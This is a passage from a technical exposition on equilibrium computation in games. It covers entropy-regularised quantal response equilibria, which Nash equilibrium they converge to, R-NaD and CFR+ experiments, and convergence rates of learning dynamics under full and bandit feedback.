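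Nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so the algorithm starts with a uniform reference and periodically resets it to the players' current strategies. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach, which is the basis of R-NaD. In the small game at $\tau=0.1$, the first solution is the usual QRE, with a Nash gap of 0.045. If the players solve the regularised game exactly after each reset, the gap falls to 0.0088 after one reset and 0.0018 after two. With a fixed uniform reference, a gap of 0.0018 would require a temperature of about 0.004.

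*The Curvature Shadow* (2026) describes the solutions from successive resets as a sequence of QREs that converges to a Nash equilibrium. After the first reset, however, they aren't QREs in the ordinary sense, because the reference is no longer uniform. The entropy-based NG$_\tau$ doesn't fall to zero at these solutions, and a version defined with the current reference changes at every reset, so NG is the score to plot. The user also has to decide how often to reset. Resetting too early updates the reference before the players are close to solving the current regularised game, and resetting too late wastes steps on a solution that is still biased.

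Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, study what happens if the reference stays fixed at a strategy that is already good. If the reference has exploitability $\varepsilon_\rho$, then the solution of the regularised game has exploitability of at most

$$\varepsilon_\rho+\|R\|_\infty\sqrt{4\varepsilon_\rho/\tau},$$

where $\|R\|_\infty$ measures the size of the payoffs. The number of actions doesn't appear, and the bound goes to zero as the reference approaches an equilibrium. It is very loose, though. For the first reset in the small game it is more than 1, when the actual gap is 0.0088. It is also never smaller than the reference's own exploitability, so it limits how much harm further training can do but can't show that the training helps.

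This kind of regularisation has worked better in practice than the bound suggests. Kubicek and colleagues attribute the first expert-level and then the first superhuman play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, to policy-gradient methods with a KL penalty towards a reference strategy. In a game that large, a temperature low enough to make the bias from a uniform reference negligible could make learning very slow. For a matrix game with a moderate ε, a fixed temperature is easier to check and usually sufficient.

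## Finding out which Nash equilibrium the regularised solution approaches

When a zero-sum matrix game has several Nash equilibria, the QRE approaches the maximum-entropy one as $\tau$ goes to zero, which is the one where the two players' strategies have the largest total entropy. In the game with the 2.5s, where player 1 always picks the second row and player 2 can play any strategy, it is the equilibrium in which player 2 picks each column with probability 0.5. In the QRE, player 2 picks the first column with probability 0.432 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.500 at $\tau=0.01$.

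### Why the limit has maximum entropy

Let $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the QRE at temperature $\tau$, $(\nu_1,\nu_2)$ any Nash equilibrium and $v$ the value of the game. Cen and colleagues describe the QRE as the saddle point of payoff plus entropy, which means that neither player can raise their own payoff plus entropy by switching. In particular, player 1 doesn't gain by switching to $\nu_1$:

$$\pi_1^\top R_1\pi_2+\tau H(\pi_1)\ \ge\ \nu_1^\top R_1\pi_2+\tau H(\nu_1)\ \ge\ v+\tau H(\nu_1).$$

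The second inequality holds because an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value against any opponent. The same reasoning for player 2 gives

$$-\pi_1^\top R_1\pi_2+\tau H(\pi_2)\ \ge\ -v+\tau H(\nu_2).$$

When we add the two lines, the payoffs and the values cancel. Dividing by $\tau$ leaves

$$H(\pi_1)+H(\pi_2)\ \ge\ H(\nu_1)+H(\nu_2).$$

So at every temperature, the QRE has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium.

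If the QREs converge along a sequence of temperatures falling to zero, their limit has a Nash gap of zero, because their gaps are at most $2\tau\log m$. The limit is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Entropy is continuous, so the limit also has at least as much entropy as every other equilibrium. Only one equilibrium can have this property because, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues, a strictly concave function such as entropy has a single maximum on a convex set. Every such sequence therefore has the same limit, so the QRE converges to it as the temperature falls to zero.

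A similar result exists for linear programs, which include zero-sum matrix games. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018) traces the study of such penalties to Fang in 1992. It also describes the other extreme, where the penalty dominates the objective and the solution approaches the maximum-entropy point of the whole feasible set, regardless of that point's objective value. In a game, this corresponds to infinite temperature, where players choose uniformly among their actions.

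### The three-row game

In the three-row game, player 1's equilibrium strategies are $(p,2p,1-3p)$ and player 2's only one is (1/3, 2/3), so the total entropy varies only with $p$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $(1-3p)^3=4p^3$, and hence

$$p=\frac{1}{3+4^{1/3}}=0.218.$$

The QRE should therefore approach (0.218, 0.436, 0.346) for player 1. Solving the softmax equations numerically confirms it:

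| $\tau$ | Player 1's strategy | Player 2, first action | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.368, 0.306, 0.326) | 0.394 | 1.766 |
| 0.1 | (0.244, 0.411, 0.345) | 0.316 | 1.701 |
| 0.01 | (0.220, 0.434, 0.346) | 0.331 | 1.698 |
| limit | (0.218, 0.436, 0.346) | 0.333 | 1.698 |

The inequality applies only to the players' total entropy. At $\tau=0.1$, player 2's entropy is 0.624, below the 0.637 of the equilibrium strategy, but player 1's entropy exceeds its equilibrium value by more than this difference.

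This game also has a more direct explanation. Whatever player 2 does, the first row's payoff plus twice the second row's equals three times the third row's. A softmax makes the logarithms of the probabilities follow the payoffs, so at every temperature

$$\log x_1+2\log x_2=3\log x_3 .$$

Among the equilibria $(p,2p,1-3p)$, only the one with $4p^3=(1-3p)^3$ satisfies this, and that is exactly the condition for maximum entropy.

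### What moves the limit

Giving the two players different temperatures changes the QRE but not the limit, as long as the ratio of the temperatures stays fixed. If player 1's temperature is 0.1 and player 2's is 0.2, player 1's strategy in the QRE is (0.269, 0.388, 0.343). With unequal temperatures, the proof shows that the limit maximises a weighted sum of the two entropies. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of player 2, so we can maximise each entropy separately and the weights don't matter.

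A non-uniform reference strategy does change the limit. For example, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives each player their own temperature and their own reference $\rho_i$. The same proof works when minus the KL divergence to the reference replaces the entropy, provided that $\rho_i$ gives every action positive probability. The limit is then the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence to the reference, known as the information projection of the reference onto the set of equilibria. In the three-row game, if player 1's reference is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the limit is (0.064, 0.127, 0.809).

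Even with a uniform reference, the limit depends on how the game is written down. If we list the third row twice, the two copies get a total probability of 0.514 at the maximum-entropy equilibrium, up from 0.346, although player 1 has no new options. This affects *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, which uses the maximum-entropy equilibrium to rate agents and lists invariance to redundant copies as one of its properties. The invariance holds if the equilibrium is unique apart from how it divides probability among copies, but not in general. Suppose agents A and B draw with each other, and C loses by 1 to A and by 2 to B. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium strategy, the maximum-entropy one is half and half, and C's rating is −1.5. If we enter A twice, C's rating rises to −1.33. A reference strategy that splits A's original share between the two copies would prevent this.

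### Which equilibria do actual algorithms reach?

Leal tested six algorithms on six small games whose equilibria are known exactly. Three return an average of the strategies they used during the run. CFR, short for counterfactual regret minimisation, keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned and plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Fictitious play plays a best response to the opponent's average past strategy. The other three algorithms return their last strategy. Multiplicative weights has no regularisation. Magnetic mirror descent, the method of *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, is run here with weak regularisation towards a fixed uniform reference strategy. R-NaD periodically resets the reference to the current strategy.

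In three games with symmetric sets of equilibria, every algorithm that converged, except fictitious play, reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In the other three games, the algorithms reached different equilibria. One of these is the three-row game with its payoffs doubled and then increased by 1, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The table gives the probability that player 1 plays the first row in the two matrix games and the probability of bluffing in Kuhn poker.

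| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR | CFR+ | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-row game | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Game with a two-dimensional set | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.264 | 0.246 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | did not converge | 0.068 | 0.203 |

Multiplicative weights and magnetic mirror descent are missing because neither converged on these games. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns which Nash equilibrium the QRE approaches and doesn't guarantee that a given algorithm will reach it.

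Running CFR+ for more iterations doesn't bring it closer to maximum entropy. In the three-row game, its first-row probability went from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, even as its exploitability fell. The cause of this drift is still unknown. A common explanation is that discarding negative regrets favours strategies with few actions, but the drift got worse when Leal replaced that step with a softmax.

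Leal then generated 180 random games, each a 2×2 game with a single mixed equilibrium plus one to three extra rows whose payoff always equals the game's value. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged on 162 of them. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all of these, to within 0.0006. CFR+ ended at strictly lower entropy in 94%, by 0.121 on average across the games. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability increases from zero, so the maximum-entropy equilibrium uses every action that any equilibrium uses. Leal's explanation for the few ties, that the maximum-entropy equilibrium lies on the edge of the set in those games, therefore can't be right.

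### A theorem about the QRE and a conjecture about R-NaD

The proof above covers lowering the temperature but not moving the reference. Leal conjectures that moving the reference leads to the same equilibrium. In any two-player zero-sum game, R-NaD would end at the information projection of its initial reference, which is the maximum-entropy equilibrium when that reference is uniform.

We can prove this for the three-row game. Each R-NaD step computes the logarithm of the new strategy from the payoffs and the logarithms of the old strategy and the reference. The payoffs cancel in $\log x_1+2\log x_2-3\log x_3$, as before, so if this quantity starts at zero, it stays zero through every step and reset. The equilibrium the algorithm reaches must then be the maximum-entropy one.

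A similar argument works in any matrix game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. Other algorithms have conserved quantities of the same kind. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that the projection of the current strategy onto the set of equilibria doesn't change as its algorithm runs. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) shows that another family of algorithms converges to a projection of the starting point. All of Leal's random games have an equilibrium that uses every action, so the mathematics predicts R-NaD's perfect score on them, and that score gives little information about how R-NaD behaves in games without such an equilibrium.

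The game with the 2.5s is one of those, and the conjecture fails there. Player 2's second column is better than the first whenever player 1 picks the first row, and equally good otherwise. With a fixed uniform reference, player 1 almost stops picking the first row as $\tau$ falls, and player 2 returns to choosing each column with probability 0.5. With a moving reference, player 2's early preference for the second column becomes part of the reference and is never reversed. If the players solve the regularised game exactly between resets, player 2's probability of the first column settles at 0.427 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.485 for $\tau=0.05$, instead of 0.5. Both limits are exact Nash equilibria, but neither has maximum entropy. I would read the evidence differently if R-NaD were usually run at very low temperatures, where the error is negligible.

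### The discrepancy in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and there is one round of betting, with a bet of one chip. Player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy, but player 1 has a family of them. Player 1 can bluff with a jack with any probability $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3, as long as they bet with a king with probability $3\alpha$ and call with a queen with probability $\alpha+1/3$. Among these equilibria, the entropy averaged over all the decisions in the game is highest at $\alpha=0.201$. R-NaD reached an exact equilibrium at $\alpha=0.180$, with 99.7% of that maximum entropy.

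Leal's follow-up, *The Curvature Shadow*, traces this difference to a small entropy shortfall. Near its peak, entropy falls with the square of the distance from it, so a shortfall of $\delta$ corresponds to a distance of about $\sqrt{2\delta/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. In Kuhn poker, $\delta$ is 0.00083 and $\kappa$ is 4.0, which gives a distance of 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0205.

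Any equilibrium close to the peak satisfies the formula, however the algorithm got there, so this agreement isn't evidence about the cause. The results with weaker regularisation are more informative. As Leal lowered the regularisation strength from 0.80 to 0.18, the distance fell from 0.0222 to 0.0115. The distance rose slightly at 0.15, and the algorithm began to cycle at 0.10. A straight line through the values at 0.20 and 0.18 would reach a distance of about 0.0025 at zero strength, so most of the discrepancy probably disappears in the limit, but the experiment can't show that all of it does.

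*The Curvature Shadow* suggests that the shortfall arises because the algorithm weights each decision by how often play reaches it. The game with the 2.5s suggests another possible cause. Kuhn poker also has actions that no equilibrium uses, such as calling a bet with a jack, and early reactions to them could permanently change the reference. That would also explain why the shortfall shrinks with weaker regularisation.

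The starting point matters much more than this discrepancy. From ten random initial strategies, R-NaD reached exact equilibria with $\alpha$ ranging from 0.057 to 0.258.

### Differences that the Nash gap cannot detect

All these equilibria have a Nash gap of zero, and they all earn the value of the game against a best-responding opponent. Their payoffs can differ only if the opponent makes mistakes that include actions no equilibrium uses. This is because each of player 1's equilibrium strategies earns exactly the value against any action that some equilibrium strategy of player 2 uses.

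In the three-row game, player 2's equilibrium strategy uses both actions, so every equilibrium strategy of player 1 earns −1/3 against every opponent. Leal still measured small differences between the R-NaD and CFR+ strategies in this game. These differences must arise because CFR+ stopped slightly short of an equilibrium.

In Kuhn poker the differences are real, though small. Leal tested the two strategies against opponents who fold or call too often. R-NaD's did at least as well as CFR+'s every time, by at most 0.0181 chips per game. We can work out why. Suppose player 2 folds a king to a bet with probability $f$, calls a bet with a jack with probability $c$, and bets a queen after a check with probability $q$, none of which happens in equilibrium. Player 1 then earns

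$$-\frac1{18}+\frac{\alpha(f+c)}2+\frac{(1-3\alpha)\,q}{6}.$$

Against opponents who fold kings or call with jacks, a higher $\alpha$ is better. R-NaD's 0.180 beats CFR+'s 0.068, but 1/3 would beat both, even though the strategy with $\alpha = 1/3$ has less entropy than R-NaD's. Against opponents who bet queens, a lower $\alpha$ is better. R-NaD's high-entropy strategy is a compromise between these cases, and high entropy is not an advantage in itself.

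Approaching the maximum-entropy equilibrium can even be a drawback. In the game with the 2.5s, player 2's second column is never worse than the first and sometimes better, yet the maximum-entropy equilibrium picks the first column half the time. If player 1 mistakenly picks the first row 10% of the time, player 2 does 0.025 per round better with this equal mix than by always picking the first column, and 0.05 better by always picking the second. Game theorists often prefer perfect equilibria, which remain sensible when players occasionally make mistakes, and the maximum-entropy equilibrium of this game isn't one. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computes a modified version of the logit QRE whose limits are always perfect in this sense.

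### Following the QRE in general-sum games

The entropy argument fails outside zero-sum games, because an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the limits of QREs are still Nash equilibria. They also proved that in almost every game, one path of QREs runs from uniform play at infinite temperature to a single Nash equilibrium, the limiting logit equilibrium. Zero-sum games with many equilibria are among the exceptions, but the entropy argument covers them.

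Take a coordination game in which both players receive 2 if they both choose their first action, 1 if they both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. Its Nash equilibria are both first, both second, and a mixture in which each player chooses the first action with probability 1/3. The two players' strategies are the same at every QRE, with

$$x=s\!\left(\frac{3x-1}{\tau}\right).$$

At infinite temperature $x$ is 1/2. Against an opponent who plays each action with probability 1/2, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 1/2, so $x$ rises as the temperature falls. It is 0.804 at $\tau=1$ and 0.9997 at $\tau=0.25$, and as $\tau$ goes to zero the path approaches the equilibrium in which both players always choose the first action. This equilibrium has zero entropy, so the path does not lead to the Nash equilibrium with the most entropy, which is the mixed one.

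Below $\tau=0.321$ there are two more QREs. At $\tau=0.25$ they have $x=0.024$ and $x=0.235$, and as the temperature falls to zero these values approach 0 and 1/3. Both QREs lie on one curve, which starts at the equilibrium where both players choose their second action, turns around at $\tau=0.321$ and returns to zero temperature at the mixed equilibrium. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that every branch except the principal one connects two Nash equilibria in this way, turning around somewhere in between. An algorithm that begins at a low temperature near one of these branches can therefore end at an equilibrium that the path from uniform play never reaches.

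The limiting logit equilibrium isn't always the best one for the players. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) connects it with risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who chooses each action with equal probability. Suppose the second action always pays 3, while the first pays 4 if the other player also chooses it and 0 if not. The first action earns only 2 on average against such an opponent, so the path leads to both players choosing the second action and earning 3, although they could earn 4 by both choosing the first.

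The principal branch can also turn around, and staying on it then means raising the temperature for a while. A program that only lowers the temperature will jump to another branch at such a turn. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) alternates between lowering the temperature and solving for the QRE again, and has to assume that no turn occurs. Turocy's method avoids this problem by treating temperature as one more coordinate of the curve, which can go up or down. Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses this approach and stops when no player could gain more than a chosen fraction of the payoff range.

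Computing the maximum-entropy equilibrium directly is no substitute in these games. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) needs mixed-integer programming to approximate it, and notes that there may be more than one. The maximum-entropy equilibrium is also very sensitive to duplicate actions. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, both swerve with probability 11/12, for a total entropy of 0.574. If "straight" appears twice in the list of actions, the entropy of this equilibrium rises to 0.689. But an equilibrium in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight now has an entropy of up to 0.693, so one of those becomes the maximum-entropy equilibrium instead.

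## Tracking a learning algorithm with each measure

While an algorithm runs, the two gaps can move in opposite directions. Suppose that each player keeps shifting from the current strategy towards the smoothed best response to the opponent's current strategy. In continuous time, this rule is

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\sigma_i-\pi_i,\qquad \sigma_i=\sigma_\tau(R_i\pi_{-i}),$$

and it is known as the smoothed best-response dynamics. If the players of the small game start at its Nash equilibrium with $\tau=0.1$, they drift away to the QRE. NG$_\tau$ falls from 0.011 to 0, and NG rises from 0 to 0.045. Only the regularised gap is certain to fall. In any zero-sum matrix game it falls at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, whatever the starting strategies.

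### Why the regularised gap falls

Write $q_i=R_i\pi_{-i}$ for the payoff vectors and $L_i$ for the log-sum-exp term $\tau\log\sum_a e^{q_i(a)/\tau}$, which is the most that player $i$ can get in payoff plus entropy. In a zero-sum game

$$\mathrm{NG}_\tau=L_1+L_2-\tau H(\pi_1)-\tau H(\pi_2).$$

$L_i$ changes because the opponent's strategy changes. The maximiser $\sigma_i$ changes too, but a small movement of a maximiser has no first-order effect on the maximum. So

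$$\frac{dL_i}{dt}=\sigma_i^\top R_i\,(\sigma_{-i}-\pi_{-i}).$$

When we add the two players' equations, the cross terms are $\sigma_1^\top R_1\sigma_2+\sigma_2^\top R_2\sigma_1$. These two terms are the payoffs the players would get if both used their smoothed best responses, so they cancel in a zero-sum game and leave $-\sigma_1^\top q_1-\sigma_2^\top q_2$.

For the entropy terms, concavity is enough. A concave function lies below its tangents, so as $\pi_i$ moves towards $\sigma_i$, its entropy changes at a rate of at least $H(\sigma_i)-H(\pi_i)$. Putting the pieces together,

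$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{NG}_\tau\ \le\ -\sum_{i=1,2}\Big[\sigma_i^\top q_i+\tau H(\sigma_i)-\tau H(\pi_i)\Big]=-\mathrm{NG}_\tau,$$

because $\sigma_i^\top q_i+\tau H(\sigma_i)$ is $L_i$. The error in the tangent step is exactly $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\sigma_i\|\pi_i)$, so NG$_\tau$ falls faster than the bound except at the QRE. For the coin-tossers at $\tau=0.1$, it starts falling at a rate of 0.493, and the bound guarantees 0.363.

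If the game isn't zero-sum, the rate of change has an extra term, $(\sigma_1-\pi_1)^\top(R_1+R_2^\top)(\sigma_2-\pi_2)$. When the two players' changes of strategy reinforce each other, this term is positive and can outweigh the decrease.

Chen and colleagues credit Hofbauer and Hopkins (2005) with showing that the regularised gap is a Lyapunov function for these dynamics, meaning that it falls along every path. Harris had used the plain gap in 1998 for exact best responses, where there are no entropy terms and the same cancellation makes NG fall exactly as $e^{-t}$. Harris's result is usually quoted as a rate of $1/t$ because it concerns fictitious play, where players move towards their best responses at speed $1/t$, so time $t$ there corresponds to only $\log t$ here.

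### The step size has to suit the temperature

A program has to take finite steps, moving each strategy a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $\sigma_i$, and if $\beta$ is too large, the players overshoot. Near the QRE of the small game at $\tau=0.1$, the continuous dynamics spiral inwards, turning through 6.7 radians while the distance to the QRE shrinks by a factor of $e$. A finite step follows a tangent to the spiral and ends up further out than the curve. In a linear approximation, the largest $\beta$ for which the players still converge is about 0.044 at $\tau=0.1$ and about 0.00045 at $\tau=0.01$. The limit falls with the square of the temperature because, near the QRE, each player's softmax reacts to the other's changes in proportion to $1/\tau$.

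With $\beta=0.02$ at $\tau=0.1$, NG$_\tau$ shrinks by about 2% per step once the players are close to the QRE. With $\beta=0.1$, players who start with uniformly random strategies never converge to the QRE. They settle into a cycle of about 15 steps, in which NG varies between about 0.13 and 0.25.

For players who know their exact payoff vectors, Faizal and colleagues prove that after $K$ steps of size $\beta$

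$$\mathrm{NG}\ \le\ (1-\beta)^K V_1+\frac{2m^2\beta}{\tau}+2\tau\log m,$$

where $V_1$ depends only on the starting strategies. The first term is what remains of the starting error, the second comes from the finite step size and the third is the smoothing bias. To bring NG below ε, $\tau$ has to be proportional to ε and $\beta$ to ε². The number of steps is then of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithm and a factor of $m^3$.

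### When players see only their own payoffs

Usually a player can't compute $R_i\pi_{-i}$, which requires both the payoff table and the opponent's strategy. Chen and colleagues analyse an algorithm, due to Leslie and Collins, that estimates the payoff vector from experience. Each player starts with a uniform strategy and an estimate $q_i$ of zero for every action, and then repeats four operations:

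1. Move the strategy a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $\sigma_\tau(q_i)$.
2. Draw an action from the new strategy and play it.
3. Observe the payoff.
4. Move the estimate for that action a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the observed payoff, and leave the other estimates alone.

The strategies have to change much more slowly than the estimates, because otherwise the payoffs change before a player's estimates can catch up. Leslie and Collins make the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ shrink to zero over time, while Chen and colleagues keep it at a small constant $c$.

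When the temperature is fixed and both step sizes shrink in proportion to one over the number of rounds, the expected NG$_\tau$ falls at the same rate, so reaching ε takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. This is fast for noisy feedback, but the constants are very large. The proof relies on the guaranteed minimum probability $\ell_\tau=[(m-1)e^{2/\tau}+1]^{-1}$, because the algorithm almost never updates its estimate for an action that it almost never plays. The proof also requires $c\le\tau\ell_\tau^3/32$, and the number of rounds contains a factor of $1/c^2$. In the small game at $\tau=0.1$, the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon$ exceeds $10^{64}$.

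For the plain gap, the temperature $\tau$ has to fall with $\varepsilon$, and the minimum probability $\ell_\tau$ becomes extremely small. With $m=10$ actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, setting $\tau=\varepsilon/(4\log m)$ makes $\ell_\tau$ about $10^{-81}$. The bound on the number of rounds contains a factor of $\ell_\tau^{-7}$, which puts it above $10^{570}$. In general, the bound grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

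Chen and colleagues fix this by mixing the softmax with the uniform strategy, giving the uniform strategy weight $\tau$. Every action then has a probability of at least $\tau/m$, and the number of rounds needed falls to about $\varepsilon^{-8}$. The exponent follows from the error bound, whose main terms are proportional to $\tau$, $\sqrt\alpha/\tau^{3/2}$ and $\beta/(\alpha\tau^2)$. To keep all three near ε, $\tau$ must be of order ε, which requires $\alpha$ of order $\varepsilon^5$ and then $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon^8$, and the players need roughly $1/\beta$ rounds for the effect of their starting point to fade. With ten actions, ε = 0.1 and the error split evenly between the terms, the bound is about $3\times10^{37}$ rounds. Both this figure and the $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rate are upper bounds, not forecasts of how long a run will take.

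### A polynomial bound without added exploration

Faizal and colleagues show that softmax learners can reach a small NG, as well as a small NG$_\tau$, without mixing a uniform distribution into their strategies for extra exploration. Their players see only their own payoffs and bring the expected NG below $\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-(8+\nu)}$ rounds. Here $\nu$ can be any positive number, but the constants grow as it approaches zero.

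Part of the improvement comes from a different Lyapunov function. NG$_\tau$ contains $-\tau H(\pi_i)$, whose curvature grows without bound as a probability goes to zero, which brings $1/\ell_\tau$ into the proof. Faizal and colleagues drop that term and track $L_1+L_2$ alone, whose curvature is at most of order $m^2/\tau$. This sum never reaches zero, and at the QRE of the small game at $\tau=0.1$ it is 0.128. But it always lies between NG and NG plus $2\tau\log m$, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on NG.

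They also divide the step size for the payoff estimates by the probability of the action just played. A rare action then gets a correspondingly larger correction when it is played, so on average all the estimates move towards their true values at the same speed. This adds noise, which grows without limit as the probabilities go to zero.

The proof controls the noise by limiting how quickly the probabilities can fall. One update multiplies an action's probability by at least $1-\beta$, so if players start with uniform strategies over $m$ actions, every action still has a probability of at least $(1-\beta)^k/m$ after $k$ rounds. Shrinking the starting error by a factor of ε takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\beta$ rounds, after which this lower bound is about $\varepsilon/m$. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, that is 0.01, whereas assuming the worst possible strategy gives $10^{-81}$. The proof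 needs a run longer than this estimate by a constant factor, which lowers the bound to a somewhat higher power of ε.

The exponential bound therefore comes from one analysis of one algorithm, and nothing here shows that it is a property of the Nash gap. It is unclear whether the original algorithm needs exponentially many rounds, because neither paper proves that it does, and Faizal and colleagues changed the algorithm's estimates as well as the proof.

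### Extragradient methods

With exact payoff vectors, Cen and colleagues do better than $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their methods build on the update

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a)\ \propto\ \pi_i(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta q_i(a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The exponential favours actions with high payoffs, and the exponent $1-\eta\tau$ pulls the strategy towards uniform. If $q_i$ comes from the opponent's current strategy, this is ordinary mirror descent, and the players overshoot just as they do with smoothed best responses.

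Suppose instead that each player could use the payoff vector against the opponent's next strategy. Cen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the QRE to the current pair would then shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ at every step. With $\eta=1/\tau$, the first step would land exactly on the QRE. This is circular, since each player's next strategy depends on the other's, but a prediction turns out to be good enough. In the predictive update method, each iteration has two stages:

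1. Apply the update with the current payoff vectors. The result is a provisional pair of strategies, the midpoint.
2. Go back to the original strategies and apply the update again, this time with the payoff vectors at the midpoint.

Suppose both players in the small game start by choosing each action with probability 0.5, with $\tau=0.1$ and the largest permitted step size, $\eta=0.476$. The first stage moves their probabilities of playing the first action from (0.5, 0.5) to the midpoint, (0.559, 0.441). Player 1's first action has a smaller advantage against the midpoint than against the starting strategies, and player 2's first action has a larger disadvantage. The second stage starts again from (0.5, 0.5) and uses these new comparisons, so player 1 moves less than in the first stage and player 2 moves more, to (0.538, 0.420).

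The predictive method permits a step size $\eta$ of up to $1/(\tau+2M)$, where $M$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, so the limit hardly changes as the temperature $\tau$ falls. Without the prediction, the step size would have to shrink in proportion to $\tau$. Near the QRE of the small game at $\tau=0.01$, the plain update converges only if $\eta$ is below about 0.045, and even with the best $\eta$ the squared distance shrinks by only 0.02% per step. The predictive method allows $\eta=0.498$ and guarantees that the KL divergence shrinks by 0.5% per step. In general, the number of steps grows as $1/\tau$ instead of $1/\tau^2$, so reaching an ε-Nash equilibrium takes only about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations. This count depends on the number of actions only through logarithms.

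A second version, optimistic multiplicative weights, reuses the payoff vectors from the previous midpoint, so it needs one set per iteration instead of two. However, its largest step size is about half as big. The two versions' curves were almost identical in Cen and colleagues' test on random games with 100 actions per player and equal step sizes.

Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, object that results of this kind are weak because the user has to choose the temperature from the planned length of the run, and the guarantee applies only at the end. An algorithm could meet the same standard by cycling for the whole run and switching to its averaged strategy at the last step. They instead prove a bound of order $(\log m)/t$ that holds at every round. In their method, each player uses a standard algorithm to update a hidden strategy,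 but plays the running average of its hidden strategies. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, a player can work out the payoff vector against the opponent's hidden strategy from two successive observed payoff vectors.

### The price of converging in every round

Under bandit feedback, where players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, the gap can shrink faster for the averaged strategies than for the strategies actually played. Standard no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight, shrink the averaged strategies' gap as $t^{-1/2}$. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove slower limits for the strategies actually played. If the players can't see each other's actions, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap, or $t^{-1/4}$ for its root mean square.

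The reason is the same as in the small game, where player 1 earns −1/3 with either action once player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy, so player 1 can't learn from the payoffs which strategy is right. Fiegel and colleagues use a pair of 2×2 games whose payoffs differ only in the first row, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. In both games, player 2's equilibrium strategy is to play each action with probability 1/2, but player 1's depends on the game. If player 2's strategy is a distance $\delta$ from equilibrium, player 1's expected payoffs in the two games differ by an amount proportional to $\delta\varepsilon$, so each round provides information proportional to $\delta^2\varepsilon^2$.

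If player 2 could stay far from equilibrium, $t$ rounds would be enough to detect an ε of about $t^{-1/2}$, but player 2 has to converge as well. If both $\delta$ and ε are about the size of the gap $g$, the total information is $tg^4$, which gives $g\approx t^{-1/4}$. If the bound is only on the expected gap, player 2 can play badly in a small fraction $g$ of the rounds and well in the rest. The total information is then $tg\cdot g^2$, which gives $g\approx t^{-1/3}$.

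The first upper bounds came some years later. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) gave rates of $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation, and Cai and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to $t^{-1/5}$. Fiegel and colleagues reached $t^{-1/4}$ by regularising with entropy and choosing $\tau$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ for a run of $T$ rounds. As an intermediate result, they showed that at a fixed temperature, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected KL divergence from the QRE to the players' strategies is at most $2(m_1+m_2)/(\tau^2t)$. In the small game at $\tau=0.1$ this bound is $3{,}200/t$, so a $1/t$ rate towards the QRE doesn't require a constant as large as $10^{64}$.

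They couldn't prove convergence for a temperature that falls gradually, and their methods with guarantees at every round require the players to share a random seed. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* removes both limitations. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier $-\sum_a\log\pi(a)$, which penalises small probabilities much more heavily and so keeps the noise in the updates bounded. With high probability, the gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$ at every round, up to logarithmic factors. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) obtains the same rate for games with states.

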